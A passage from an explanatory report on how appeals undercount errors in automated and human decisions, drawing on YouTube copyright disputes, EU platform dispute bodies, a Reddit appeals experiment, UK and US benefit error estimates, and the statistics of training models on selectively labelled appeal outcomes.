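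A user can lose every appeal even when the removal was wrong. In October 2026, a company called Media Nov Records claimed to own musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that is in the public domain. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube's automated system took down her video, put a strike on her channel (a formal warning; several can close a channel) and rejected both of her appeals. The company ignored her messages but dropped the claim within minutes of a reporter's email. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) also reports that the company withdrew the claim. A count of appeals would include her two rejections and wrongly suggest that the removal was correct.

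### Why platforms' figures are hard to compare

Pingen reported the broadest figures, which cover the EU. Users there contested 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. That total combines very different decisions, such as hiding a comment and closing a business's account. A platform that removes a lot of spam could have a low appeal rate because spammers rarely appeal, even if it often makes mistakes about other users.

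Even within one company, dispute rates vary with how the copyright claim or removal request was made. YouTube reports that in the second half of 2023, uploaders contested 0.4% of claims made through Content ID, its automated copyright system. They contested 1.5–1.8% of removals requested through two other tools with limited access, and 7.5% of those requested through a web form that anyone can use. If one platform published only its web-form figures and another only its automated ones, the first would appear to have a dispute rate about 18 times as high.

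Part of that difference probably comes from errors, since YouTube judged about 6% of the web-form requests to be abusive and rejected them. Uploaders also have more to lose from a web-form request, which takes the video down if it succeeds. More than 90% of Content ID claims in 2025 left the video up and sent the advertising money to the claimant, so an uploader whose video earns a few cents has little reason to object.

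"Success" also has several meanings. On many platforms, it means the platform changed its own decision. In a Content ID dispute, it means the claimant released the claim or failed to reply within 30 days, so YouTube may never find out who was right. The number of disputes also depends on when they are counted. YouTube counted disputes over its 2023 claims in April 2024, but uploaders can dispute a claim at any time, so a later count would have been higher.

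### What is known about the people who appeal

An early survey by Sarah Myers West, published in 2018, asked 519 social media users about removals by software and human moderators. Lyons and colleagues report that 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply. Some platforms offered no review.

Nearly half of the people who answered had appealed, but this doesn't show how often ordinary users appeal. The respondents had come to a website that collects reports of takedowns, so they were probably more upset and better informed than most users. Platforms have also expanded their appeal systems since then. The reasons people gave are more useful than the proportions, and the expectation of being ignored resembles what PIP claimants said about the DWP.

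Users submitted about 524,000 cases between October 2020 and June 2021 to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions on Facebook and Instagram. According to the board's figures, 46% of the cases came from the US and Canada, 22% from Europe, and 16% from Latin America and the Caribbean. The remaining 16% came from Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Oceania combined, although the Asia-Pacific region alone had more than 40% of Facebook's monthly users.

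The board said it didn't believe these shares matched where the problems were, and that users in Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East probably had more trouble with Facebook than users elsewhere. The figures support this suspicion but don't prove it, because comparing appeal rates would also require knowing how many posts Meta removed in each region and how many of the affected users had first appealed to Meta, as the board requires. If the board had relied on its caseload alone, it would have concluded that Meta's moderation was worst in North America.

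Information about language, account size or ethnicity is even scarcer. YouTube's copyright report counts disputes by tool and by stage, but not by who the uploader is, so we can't tell whether professional channels dispute more than people posting family videos, or whether people who don't speak English well give up more often. Both seem likely, given the patterns in property tax and welfare benefit appeals.

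### Content ID disputes

Platforms publish more detail about copyright appeals than about any other kind. YouTube's Content ID software checks people's videos for matches with reference files, such as songs or films, supplied by companies with access to the system. If an uploader disputes a match, the company claiming the material reviews the dispute, not YouTube. If the company rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and the company must then either release the claim or make a legal request to remove the video. If the video is removed, the uploader's last option within YouTube is to file a counter-notice, a legal statement that they have the right to post it.

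YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 cover slightly more than a billion claims. Here they are per million:

| What happened | Per million claims |
| --- | --- |
| Uploader did not challenge the claim | 995,793 |
| Uploader disputed the claim | 4,114 |
| Dispute succeeded | 2,731 |
| Dispute failed | 1,383 |
| Uploader appealed (including 93 who skipped the dispute stage) | 176 |
| Appeal succeeded | 96 |
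| Appeal failed and the video came down | 13 |
| Uploader sent a counter-notice | 3 |

Only 6% of people whose dispute failed went on to appeal, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. Those who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases than those who did. Appealing also carried a new risk, because it can lead to a legal removal and a strike. In about five out of six failed appeals, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video, which often avoids the strike. A professional with a valid licence might do the same to protect a channel they rely on for income.

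In 2025, uploaders disputed 0.51% of claims and won 67% of those disputes. Those who lost a dispute and appealed won 75% of the time. Successful disputes totaled about 8.7 million, or 0.35% of all claims. If all of those claims were wrong, the overall error rate was at least 0.35%, but it could be almost anything above that. If 1% of the undisputed claims were also wrong, that would be another 25 million errors, nearly three times the number of claims released through disputes.

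The 0.35% isn't a firm minimum either, because a claimant who doesn't reply may not think the video is worth the trouble. YouTube could make the figure more informative by publishing separate counts of claims that companies released and claims that expired.

YouTube uploaders dispute manual copyright claims about twice as often as automated ones, at 1.13% versus 0.54%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. TorrentFreak suggests that human involvement triggers more complaints. Another explanation is that people make manual claims about material that software can't match easily, such as short clips in a review, where the uploader is more likely to have a defence.

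Automated errors can also come in large batches. A news channel once submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover to Content ID, and the system then made claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's own. YouTube says a single bad file can affect thousands of videos. If only three of 3,000 people dispute the claims against them, the number of disputes greatly understates the number of errors.

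Researchers can test Content ID without waiting for disputes by uploading material whose copyright status they already know. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to see how accurately it treated different types of work.

### Why so few people send counter-notices

In 2017, the European Commission said that fully automated removal was appropriate in some cases and that safeguards such as counter-notices could correct mistakes. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2017) argued that such safeguards could not correct these mistakes.

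Evidence from copyright supports the objection. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (2022), Fiala and Husovec review studies in which people often contested less than 1% of removals. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found problems with 28% of the requests in a sample sent to Google's web search. A questionable request can still be legitimate, since the sender may own the work but fill in the form badly. Even so, problems were far more common in that sample than challenges were in the studies Fiala and Husovec review.

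Urban and her colleagues also interviewed 29 online services, which said that users found counter-notices confusing or intimidating. Under US law, the sender of a counter-notice must give a name and address, swear to parts of it under penalty of perjury and accept the authority of a court. The claimant, who may be a large company, then knows whom to sue. Even if the claimant does nothing, the post normally stays down for at least ten business days, by which time a news clip may have lost most of its audience. These reasons are plausible, but they come from the services rather than from people who chose not to send a counter-notice.

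Few people send a counter-notice, and those who do often get no further. YouTube passed on only 21% of the counter-notices it received over removals in the second half of 2023. It rejected most of the others because they lacked required details, such as an address, or failed to explain the uploader's right to use the material. In one of its examples, a person wrote only that they had credited the owner, which isn't the same as having permission. YouTube's figures don't separate people who had no case from those who may have had a licence but not known what to write.

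Platforms have good reason to remove too much, because they risk liability if they leave up illegal material but usually face no penalty for removing something lawful. Fiala and Husovec describe a 2004 test by Sjoera Nas, who posted an 1871 work by the Dutch author Multatuli through ten internet providers, then demanded its removal on behalf of an invented copyright owner. Seven providers took it down or blocked it, even though it was marked on the page as being in the public domain.

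### Would people complain more if they could win?

Fiala and Husovec tested this in a laboratory game with 148 students in the Netherlands. The students made the decisions, not software. One played the platform and had 15 seconds to judge whether a maze could be solved, which stood for deciding whether a post was illegal. Another played the creator and had 30 seconds with the same maze. The creator lost 4 tokens if the platform took the post down. The platform lost nothing by taking down a lawful post unless the creator objected, but each illegal post it left up added 10 percentage points to its risk of losing its earnings from five rounds.

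In the basic game, an objection cost the creator 2 tokens and reached the platform only a quarter of the time. Even if the platform accepted every objection it received, the creator would recover only 1 token on average, so objecting lost tokens overall. The students learned this quickly, objecting to 20% of takedowns in the first 15 rounds and 12% in the last 15. By then, 42% of the platforms' decisions were wrong, mostly because they took down lawful posts.

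Other students could take a failed objection to an outside dispute body for 5 tokens. If they won, the platform paid them 8 tokens and they recovered the 4 they had lost. A student certain of being right would spend 7 tokens in all to get back 12, while one with an even chance would get back only 6 on average. This is close to Shavell's separation condition, under which appealing is worthwhile only for people with good cases.

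When the dispute body was available, creators objected to 44% of takedowns, and the share of cases that ended correctly rose from 58% to 75%. Platforms earned less and creators earned more, but their combined earnings did not change significantly. The rise in objections is the more important result because it suggests that people can stay silent when they expect to lose, even if they care about the outcome.

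The gain in accuracy is less impressive because the researchers programmed the dispute body to always be right. The platforms' first decisions didn't become significantly more accurate overall. Platforms wrongly took down fewer posts (19% of decisions instead of 30%) but may have wrongly left up more (18% instead of 12%), an error that gives the creator no reason to complain. First decisions improved on easy mazes, from 61% to 74% correct, but not on difficult ones.

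The game also leaves out most of the differences between people that matter in real appeals. Every student knew the rules, understood the language and paid the same fee. Fiala and Husovec acknowledge that real creators may also choose not to appeal because the post isn't worth the effort, because they assume the platform knows the law better, or because they fear that the platform will quietly show their posts to fewer people. A better chance of winning wouldn't remove those reasons.

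### The EU's outside dispute bodies

The DSA puts a version of this idea into law. If a certified body sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds the user's costs. Users pay little or nothing to bring a case. The original proposal would have made the bodies' decisions binding, as in the laboratory, but the final law doesn't, so a user can win and still not get the post back.

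The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The number of disputes is tiny compared with the many millions of decisions that users contest through platforms' own procedures. Users who reach these bodies are probably a very unusual group, because they have to know that the bodies exist and still want to argue after losing once.

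Overturn rates also depend on how a body treats a platform that doesn't respond. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, finds for the user by default if the platform fails to provide the disputed content. More than three-quarters of the about 1,500 decisions in its first transparency report, published in 2025, went against the platform, but that share includes default decisions.

Defaults can greatly raise the overturn rate. Suppose a body decides 100 cases and users win 75 of them, 50 by default because the platform did not reply. Users won only 25 of the 50 cases in which somebody examined the post, so the overturn rate on the merits is 50% instead of 75%. As with the tax audits, a missing reply is poor evidence of who was right, though here the default rule favours the individual. The rule gives platforms a reason to cooperate, but a body that wants to measure errors should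 report defaults separately.

### Extra steps on Reddit

Reddit's volunteer moderators receive more appeals than they want to read, which is the opposite of the problem in the laboratory. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested a way to reduce the number of appeals in r/pics, a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. Human moderators decided the bans and the appeals, and software handled only the intake.

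From April to August 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 880 people who appealed a ban to the normal process or to a bot. The bot hid each appeal from moderators until the person filled in a form that asked what they had done, what rule led to the ban and whether they would act differently in future. They also had to pick which of five sample comments the community would allow. People who finished typically took just under five minutes.

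| | Normal process | Extra form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that got a reply | 263 | 105 |
| Bans lifted | 48 | 42 |
| Bans lifted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |

The form cut the number of appeals that had to be read by 70% but hardly changed the number of bans lifted, so it seems to have stopped mostly weak appeals. The researchers found more evidence for this by training a model on 6,543 older appeals to predict from a person's first message whether their appeal would succeed. People with a higher predicted chance of success were more likely to finish the form. Only 9% of those who wrote abusive messages finished it, compared with 33% of the others.

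Of the 311 people who abandoned their appeals in Atreja and colleagues' study, 259 had not written an abusive message. According to their own regression, about a third of people whose first message gave them an even chance of success would still have given up. The study's conclusion that the people who gave up were insincere or abusive therefore goes too far.

The similar number of lifted bans is also weaker evidence than it looks. So few appeals succeeded that the difference between the groups is uncertain. The form could have prevented about 24 of the 442 people from winning an appeal, or half of those who would otherwise have won, but it could also have led to about 11 more successes. The form also discouraged some people while giving moderators helpful information about the rest, and these effects could offset each other. If 15 people with good cases gave up but the information led moderators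 to lift nine other bans, the total would fall by only six, from 48 to 42.

The researchers collected no demographic data, so they couldn't check who gave up. The form was only in English, which they say may have made it harder for people with another first language. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the original message had included the reason. The researchers then made people copy the reason into the form.

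A more basic problem is that the form suits people who broke a rule and regret it. Moderators wanted to see that people had reflected on their behaviour and understood the community's rules. Someone who had done nothing wrong could say so, but might seem to lack remorse. Many of the lifted bans were probably second chances rather than corrections of mistakes, so the form could discourage wrongly banned people from appealing even if it didn't reduce the number of bans lifted.

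The bot archived the abandoned appeals, so moderators could have reviewed a random 100 of the 311 and recorded how many bans they would have lifted and how many they should never have imposed.

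## Which errors never reach an appeal?

Many errors never reach an appeal because nobody is in the position of a banned Reddit user, who knows about the ban and wants moderators to lift it. An error may benefit the person the decision is about, harm somebody else, or affect a person who never learns of the decision.

### Mistakes in the claimant's favour

Shavell's case for appeals relies on disappointed litigants to point out errors. A claimant who receives too much money may know just as much about the error, but is unlikely to appeal a decision that benefits them.

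The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates the size of these errors by having specialists check a sample of benefit claims. It measures five or six benefits a year and reuses older rates for most of the others, according to the National Audit Office (2026), which audits public spending. The table gives estimates for the year to March 2026 from the DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), which doesn't separate mistakes by software from those by officials.

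| Cause | Paid too much | Paid too little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | £6.8 billion | None |
| Claimants' mistakes | £2.0 billion | Not counted |
| Authorities' mistakes | £1.1 billion | £1.2 billion |
| Total | £9.9 billion (3.2% of spending) | £1.2 billion (0.4%) |

Overpayments were about eight times as large as underpayments, but fraud and claimants' mistakes account for almost all of the difference. The authorities' own mistakes resulted in about as much in overpayments as in underpayments, so nearly half of the money involved in those mistakes went to people who had no reason to appeal.

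These totals depend on what counts as an error. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that claimants could have received another £3.7 billion by reporting their circumstances accurately. The department used to count this money as underpaid, but recently stopped because the law doesn't entitle people to an increase until they provide the information. The official PIP underpayment figure of £70 million therefore leaves out £950 million. The main PIP overpayment figure of £660 million also leaves out £1.03 billion paid to people whose needs had fallen but whom the department wouldn't expect to know they should report it.

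The sample covers benefits in payment, so it leaves out people the DWP refused outright. PIP's underpayment rate of 0.2% therefore doesn't show that wrong refusals are rare. Appeals can reveal wrong refusals but hardly ever overpayments.

Some claimants in the sample don't cooperate with the check, and the department eventually stops their benefit. The IRS usually treats such silence as proof of an error, but the department assumes fraud only if it already had a suspicion. It leaves most of the other cases out of the main estimates as inconclusive. Those cases were worth £1.1 billion, as much as all the overpayments that the authorities caused.

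### Checking awards before payment

The US Social Security Administration checks disability awards for errors in claimants' favour. State examiners make the first decisions on claims, and the law requires the agency to review at least half of their awards before payment starts.

In fiscal 2024, reviewers checked 354,496 awards and sent 4.1% back to the states for correction, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. The agency expected 5,707 awards, or 1.6% of those checked, to become refusals. It reviewed 72% of awards involving both of its disability programmes but only 44% of those involving disability insurance alone, so the 1.6% figure isn't an error rate for all awards.

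A person who loses an award this way can appeal. The agency expects only about 3,140 of the 5,707 refusals to stand after all appeals, so about 45% of these claimants should eventually get their benefits. Some may win because they find new evidence or their health gets worse, but many of the original awards were probably at least defensible. Without appeals, nobody would have tested the reviewers' judgement.

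The agency estimates that the reviews save about $12 for every $1 spent, including the cost of those appeals. Reviews save money only when they correct favourable errors. Correcting a wrong refusal increases spending, so a check on refusals would look like a waste of money by the same measure, however many people it helped.

### When only one side can appeal

In US criminal cases, a convicted defendant can appeal, but the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence stops the prosecution from appealing an acquittal. *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* (Stith, 1990) examined the consequences of this asymmetry. A judge who wants to avoid reversal has a reason to settle doubtful points in the defendant's favour. If such a ruling is wrong and leads to an acquittal, no higher court can undo the verdict.

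According to Hubert, the more favourable conclusions about appeals in models of trial judges assume either that the two sides are similarly placed or that judges don't mind being reversed. If neither assumption holds, appeals can have harmful effects, and assigning cases to judges at random doesn't prevent them.

An invented example shows how the same pressure could affect a benefit agency. Its software awards the benefit to claims that score above a cut-off, which managers set separately for two regions. Each region has 1,000 applicants a year, half of whom qualify. Half of those wrongly refused in region A appeal, compared with 5% in region B. All of them win, and nobody else appeals. Managers lower a region's cut-off whenever it has more than 10 successful appeals in a year. Each reduction halves the region's wrong refusals and doubles its wrong awards.

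| | Wrong refusals | Successful appeals | Wrong awards | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region A, year 1 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 200 |
| Region A, year 2 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Region A, year 3 | 40 | 20 | 160 | 200 |
| Region A, year 4 | 20 | 10 | 320 | 340 |
| Region B, every year | 160 | 8 | 40 | 200 |

The first reduction lowers total errors in region A from 200 to 160. But the managers see only the successful appeals, so they keep making reductions. By year 4, successful appeals have fallen by seven-eighths and total errors have risen by 70%. In region B, the managers never change anything, although it now has eight times as many wrong refusals as region A. If both regions shared one cut-off, A's appeals would make decisions more lenient in B too.

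Stith's argument applies only partly here. Criminal law tolerates some wrongful acquittals because convicting an innocent person is worse. An agency might reasonably prefer overpaying people to leaving them without money, but it should decide how much overpayment to accept, and the managers in the example never did. Defendants also know that they have been convicted, and those facing prison have a right to a lawyer. In the example, by contrast, only the region where people appeal benefits from the leniency.

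Real agencies are also pushed towards refusing claims by budgets, fraud targets and checks on awards. A Social Security examiner who wants to avoid having cases sent back has a reason to refuse doubtful claims. The UK estimates show no sign of a drift towards leniency, even though claimants can appeal and the government can't appeal against its own overly generous awards. The authorities' mistakes on PIP came to £50 million in overpayments and £70 million in underpayments, and the underpayment figure leaves out everyone wrongly refused. The direction of drift probably depends on which errors cause the decision maker more trouble, and successful appeals are only one source of trouble.

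### Harm to people outside the case

An error that favours one person often harms someone else. Suppose the owners of ten identical homes, each worth $200,000, must together pay $28,000 in property tax, or $2,800 each. If the assessor's model values one home at $100,000, its owner pays about $1,470 and the others pay about $2,950 each. The others' valuations are correct, so a claim that the assessor overvalued their homes should fail.

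With 10,000 homes instead of ten, the same mistake would cost each of the other owners about 14 cents. Hardly anyone would complain about 14 cents, even if they had the right to, and courts are often reluctant to grant that right. In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), the US Supreme Court refused to let a federal taxpayer challenge a spending programme, because her share of the money was tiny and millions of others had the same interest. The Court noted that city taxpayers have a more direct stake in how their city spends money.

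Mistakes in a claimant's favour usually go unappealed, but in Massachusetts a former employer can appeal an award of unemployment benefits. It often has reason to, because successful claims can raise its taxes. Judges therefore get a chance to correct these mistakes, although companies that deal with many claims are probably better at using the procedure than small shops.

Rankings create a different problem, because an error in one person's application can harm someone else. Suppose an employer interviews the ten applicants its software ranks highest. The software counts one man's last job twice and puts him tenth, which pushes a woman down to eleventh. If she complains, a reviewer who rechecks her application will find that her score is right and uphold the rejection. To find the error, the reviewer would have to check the applications ranked above hers, which she can't see.

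The EU's Digital Services Act lets a person who reports a post as illegal challenge an online platform's refusal to remove it, even if they aren't the target of the post. They can use the same free complaint procedure and outside dispute bodies as someone whose post the platform took down. If they gave contact details, the platform must tell them what it decided and how to contest it.

Only someone who has reported a post can appeal a platform's refusal to remove it. A woman whose former partner posts private photos of her in a closed group may not find out for months, and until somebody reports the photos, there is no refusal to appeal. A platform could therefore leave up many harmful posts and receive few complaints about them.

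### Decisions that people never hear about

When software filters out an applicant's CV, the applicant may hear nothing and assume that someone else was better qualified. If software never shows a person a job advertisement, that person has no rejection to question.

Sometimes people know about the decision but not the software. UnitedHealth says nH Predict helps its staff choose when to review a patient's nursing-home stay. A patient could appeal the decision to end her stay without learning that a prediction had influenced the date of the review.

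Court records are a poor guide to how often the lack of an explanation is an obstacle. It was the main obstacle in only 7% of the 168 legal cases Stewart collected, but Stewart warns that people who receive no explanation may never sue, so their cases would not appear in court records.

Errors can go unnoticed for decades, whether or not software is involved. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that 5% of State Pension claims are underpaid. One major cause is missing records of Home Responsibilities Protection, a scheme that from 1978 to 2010 protected the pensions of people caring for others at home. A pensioner is unlikely to notice from her weekly payment that a year from the 1980s is missing from her record. The government now has to look for people who may be affected and invite them to apply for a correction.

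Platforms can also make posts harder to find without removing them. In 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, learned from other people that his account on X had become hard to find in searches. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they restricted a post's visibility and say whether they used automation. An Amsterdam court ruled in 2024 that X had broken the law by not giving Mekić a proper explanation.

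### Duties to tell people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions based solely on automated processing. This rule could leave out a hiring filter if a recruiter makes the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders and employers to notify people they reject because of a report from a credit bureau or background-check company. The Act generally doesn't cover an employer's own scoring of applications.

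The EU's AI Act goes further because it also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Article 86 lets someone obtain a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main reasons for the result. This right applies only if the decision affects them significantly and the system's use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.

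Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but people can't really use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July so that the rules defining these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. While the amendment was still a proposal, the European Commission told national governments in a presentation, included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that Article 86 would have no practical effect until those rules applied, because no system would yet count as high-risk.

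The delay matters even more for people who don't know about the software. Article 86 helps only those who ask for an explanation, so they must already suspect something. Article 26(11), which also takes effect on 2 December 2027, requires organisations to tell people that a high-risk system is being used to make or help make decisions about them. Until then, the Act doesn't require an employer to tell a job applicant that an AI system filtered her CV, although it does require chatbot makers to ensure that she knows when she is talking to one.

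The Act covers a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, so a company could keep using an unchanged hiring filter outside these rules indefinitely. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they don't change.

Even a clear explanation may not reveal an error. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that explanations of what would have changed the result, such as having one more internship, are a poor way to detect errors in data or computation. They also argue that a person who wants to contest a decision has to find the error herself. If the software had missed an internship on an applicant's CV, the explanation would sound to the applicant like ordinary career advice.

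Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes themselves. An applicant could enter the internships she had really done, and if the system then offered her an interview, she would have good reason to think it had misread her CV.

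## What does a model learn when appeals are its record of mistakes?

Decision software learns from past cases, each paired with the outcome it should have had. Appeals are an attractive source of those outcomes because the agency has already paid for a reviewer to check each case. But a denial that nobody appealed has no checked outcome, so whoever trains the next version of the software has to decide what outcome to record for it.

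### Why the checked cases are unusual

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this kind of gap. A label is the true outcome of a case, such as whether a borrower repaid. Labels are selective when someone's earlier choice determines which cases have one. In the paper's example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant on bail.

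A bank has the same problem. It learns who repays only among the people it lends to, so it sees its mistaken approvals but never its mistaken refusals. An agency that relies on appeals sees some of its mistaken refusals and almost none of its mistaken awards. Its record is also filtered a second time, because no one checks a refusal unless the refused person appeals. Medical researchers have long studied a related problem called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test, the results can make a diagnostic method look more or less accurate than it is.

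Whether the gap does harm depends on why the labels are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Statisticians now sort such processes into three categories, which a textbook chapter, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, traces to his paper. Here is what each would mean for appeals:

- Missing completely at random: every denial has the same chance of an appeal, as if a lottery chose them. The overturn rate would then equal the error rate.
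- Missing at random: the chance of an appeal depends only on things in the file, such as how far a person lives from the office. Comparing people who live equally far away would remove the distortion.
- Missing not at random: the chance depends on whether the denial was wrong, even among people whose files look the same.

Appeals belong in the last category. In the example of groups A and B, a wrongly denied person is five times as likely to appeal as a rightly denied one. This difference is expected when an appeal system works well, because Shavell's argument for appeals depends on wronged people filing and everyone else not filing. The better appeals work as a remedy, therefore, the less the appealed cases resemble the rest.

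### Two ways to fill in the blanks

The simplest approach is to treat every unappealed denial as correct. In the example, this gives an error rate of 5% in A and 2% in B, when the true rates are 10% and 20%. Suppose the agency focuses each year's retraining on the group that seems to have more errors, and this halves that group's wrong denials.

| Year | Wrong denials in A | Wrong denials in B | Corrections in A | Corrections in B | Group the agency works on |
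| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 20 | A |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 25 | 20 | A |
| 3 | 25 | 200 | 12.5 | 20 | B |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 12.5 | 10 | A |

B starts with twice as many errors as A, and by year 3 it has eight times as many. After that the ratio moves back and forth between four and eight. If the agency worked in smaller steps, the ratio would settle at five, because wronged people in A are five times as likely to appeal as those in B. The two groups would then produce equal numbers of corrections, and the agency would believe it had made the groups' error counts equal. If people in B became discouraged and their appeal rate halved, the ratio would settle at ten.

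The gap can grow faster when refusals that nobody appealed go into the training data as correct. Suppose that everyone with two part-time jobs qualifies for a benefit. In each group, 300 such people apply, and the software pays 100 and refuses 200. In A, half of those refused appeal and win, so the data list 200 of the 300 as qualifying. In B, only a tenth appeal and win, so the data list 120. If the next version can tell the groups apart by postcode, and pays any type of applicant that the data list as qualifying more than half the time, it will pay all 300 people in A and refuse all 300 in B. A year later, only 30 people in B have appealed and won, so the new data list 30 of the 300 as qualifying, down from 120.

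Testing a model on the same records doesn't reveal the problem. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the system people want to improve. Such a test would count 180 mistakes against a better model that approved the 180 people in B whose wrongful denials were never corrected.

The other approach is to train only on appealed cases. The model's estimated error rates then equal the overturn rates, 36% in A and 56% in B. Suppose the agency uses these inflated estimates to reverse any denial that is more likely wrong than right. It would change nothing in A and reverse all 1,000 denials in B, correcting 200 errors and creating 800 wrong awards. Nobody appeals a wrong award, so the next year's record would contain no appeals from B.

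A real model would use many more details than a person's group, and its estimates would vary from person to person. The extra details help only if they explain why some people file appeals and others don't.

### Counting each correction more than once

Several methods are designed to estimate the share of denials that are wrong from a record like this. The table shows each method's estimate for the same example.

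| Method | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 10% | 20% |
| Weighting by the appeal rate among wronged people | 10% | 20% |
| Weighting by the ordinary appeal rate | 36% | 56% |
| Bounds with no assumptions about unappealed denials | 5–91% | 2–98% |
| Bounds if unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones | 5–36% | 2–56% |
| Random audit of 100 unappealed denials per group (typical 95% range) | 6–14% | 13–27% |

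Weighting starts from the idea that each correction stands for other errors that nobody reported. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, developed it for data in which some positive cases carry a label and everything else is unknown, such as medical records that list only the diseases doctors have diagnosed. An overturned denial is a positive case of this kind. If e is the chance that an error gets a label, each labelled error counts as 1/e errors:

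estimated errors = corrections ÷ e

In A this is 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100, and in B it is 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200. For training, the method also has to remove the hidden errors from the cases that look correct. Each correction in B therefore adds ten wrong denials to the data and removes nine apparently correct ones. Without weighting, B has 980 apparently correct denials. Removing 9 × 20 = 180 leaves 800, the true number of correct denials.

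This works perfectly because the example supplies e, the share of wronged people who appeal. A real agency doesn't know that share. It knows only the share of all denials that people appeal, which is 14% in A and 3.6% in B. Using that rate in place of e gives 357 errors in A and 556 in B. These are just the overturn rates multiplied by the number of denials, because dividing by the ordinary appeal rate adjusts only for how many denials went unappealed.

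More appeal data wouldn't show how many of B's denials were wrong. B's record has 36 appeals and 20 corrections. Those 20 corrections could come from 200 wrong denials with a tenth of the wronged appealing, or from 40 wrong denials with half of them appealing. Bekker and colleagues explain that few labels can mean either few positive cases or a low chance of labelling each one, so an analyst has to add an assumption from outside the data.

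Weighting has two other requirements. Every overturned denial must really have been wrong, which can't safely be assumed where insurers or agencies concede cases to save trouble. And e must be above zero, because people who never learn of a decision produce no corrections to multiply. Very low values are nearly as bad. If only 1% of 200 people wronged each year appealed, the agency would on average see two corrections and estimate 200 errors, but in about one year in seven it would see none and estimate zero.

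An agency could also estimate e from a single fault that affects many people. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) does something similar with complaints to city governments. When several residents report the same fallen tree, the first report proves that the problem exists, and the later ones show how readily people there report it. A wrong denial usually affects one person, so there are no duplicates, but a software fault can affect hundreds. If an agency discovers that a bad data match led to 300 denials, and 30 of those people had already appealed, it has an estimate of e for that kind of fault. The estimate may not apply to other mistakes, which may be easier or harder to notice.

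### Modelling who files

A selection model tries to estimate the decision to appeal and the error together. The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman. Adapted to yes-or-no outcomes, it has two parts:

a person appeals if a·z + u > 0

a denial is wrong if b·x + v > 0

Here z and x are facts in the file, a and b are weights the model estimates, and u and v stand for everything the file leaves out. The model allows u and v to be correlated, so it can represent wrongly denied people being more likely to appeal, but it assumes that both follow bell curves. It also works much better if z includes something that affects whether people appeal but is unrelated to whether the denial was wrong.

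Enclosing an appeal form with a random half of the letters would provide that. Suppose the form raises appeals in B from 36 to 160 per 1,000 denials, and corrections from 20 to 80. The agency then knows there are at least 80 errors. To estimate the total, the model has to predict what would happen if all 1,000 people appealed, although the data stop at 160 appeals. If the true number of errors is 200, a straight line through the two points overestimates it at about 490, and the bell-curve model, which also fits both points exactly, gives about 380.

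Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) prove in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* that data with only some positives labelled can reveal both the true rate of positives and the chance that a positive is labelled, provided both follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve. With appeals, these quantities need not follow that curve, and the appeal record alone can't show whether they do.

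### Bounds and random checks

An agency can also settle for bounds on each group's errors, as with the insurance figures. Even the narrower ranges in the table overlap, so the agency can't say which group has more errors, but it avoids drawing a conclusion the data don't support.

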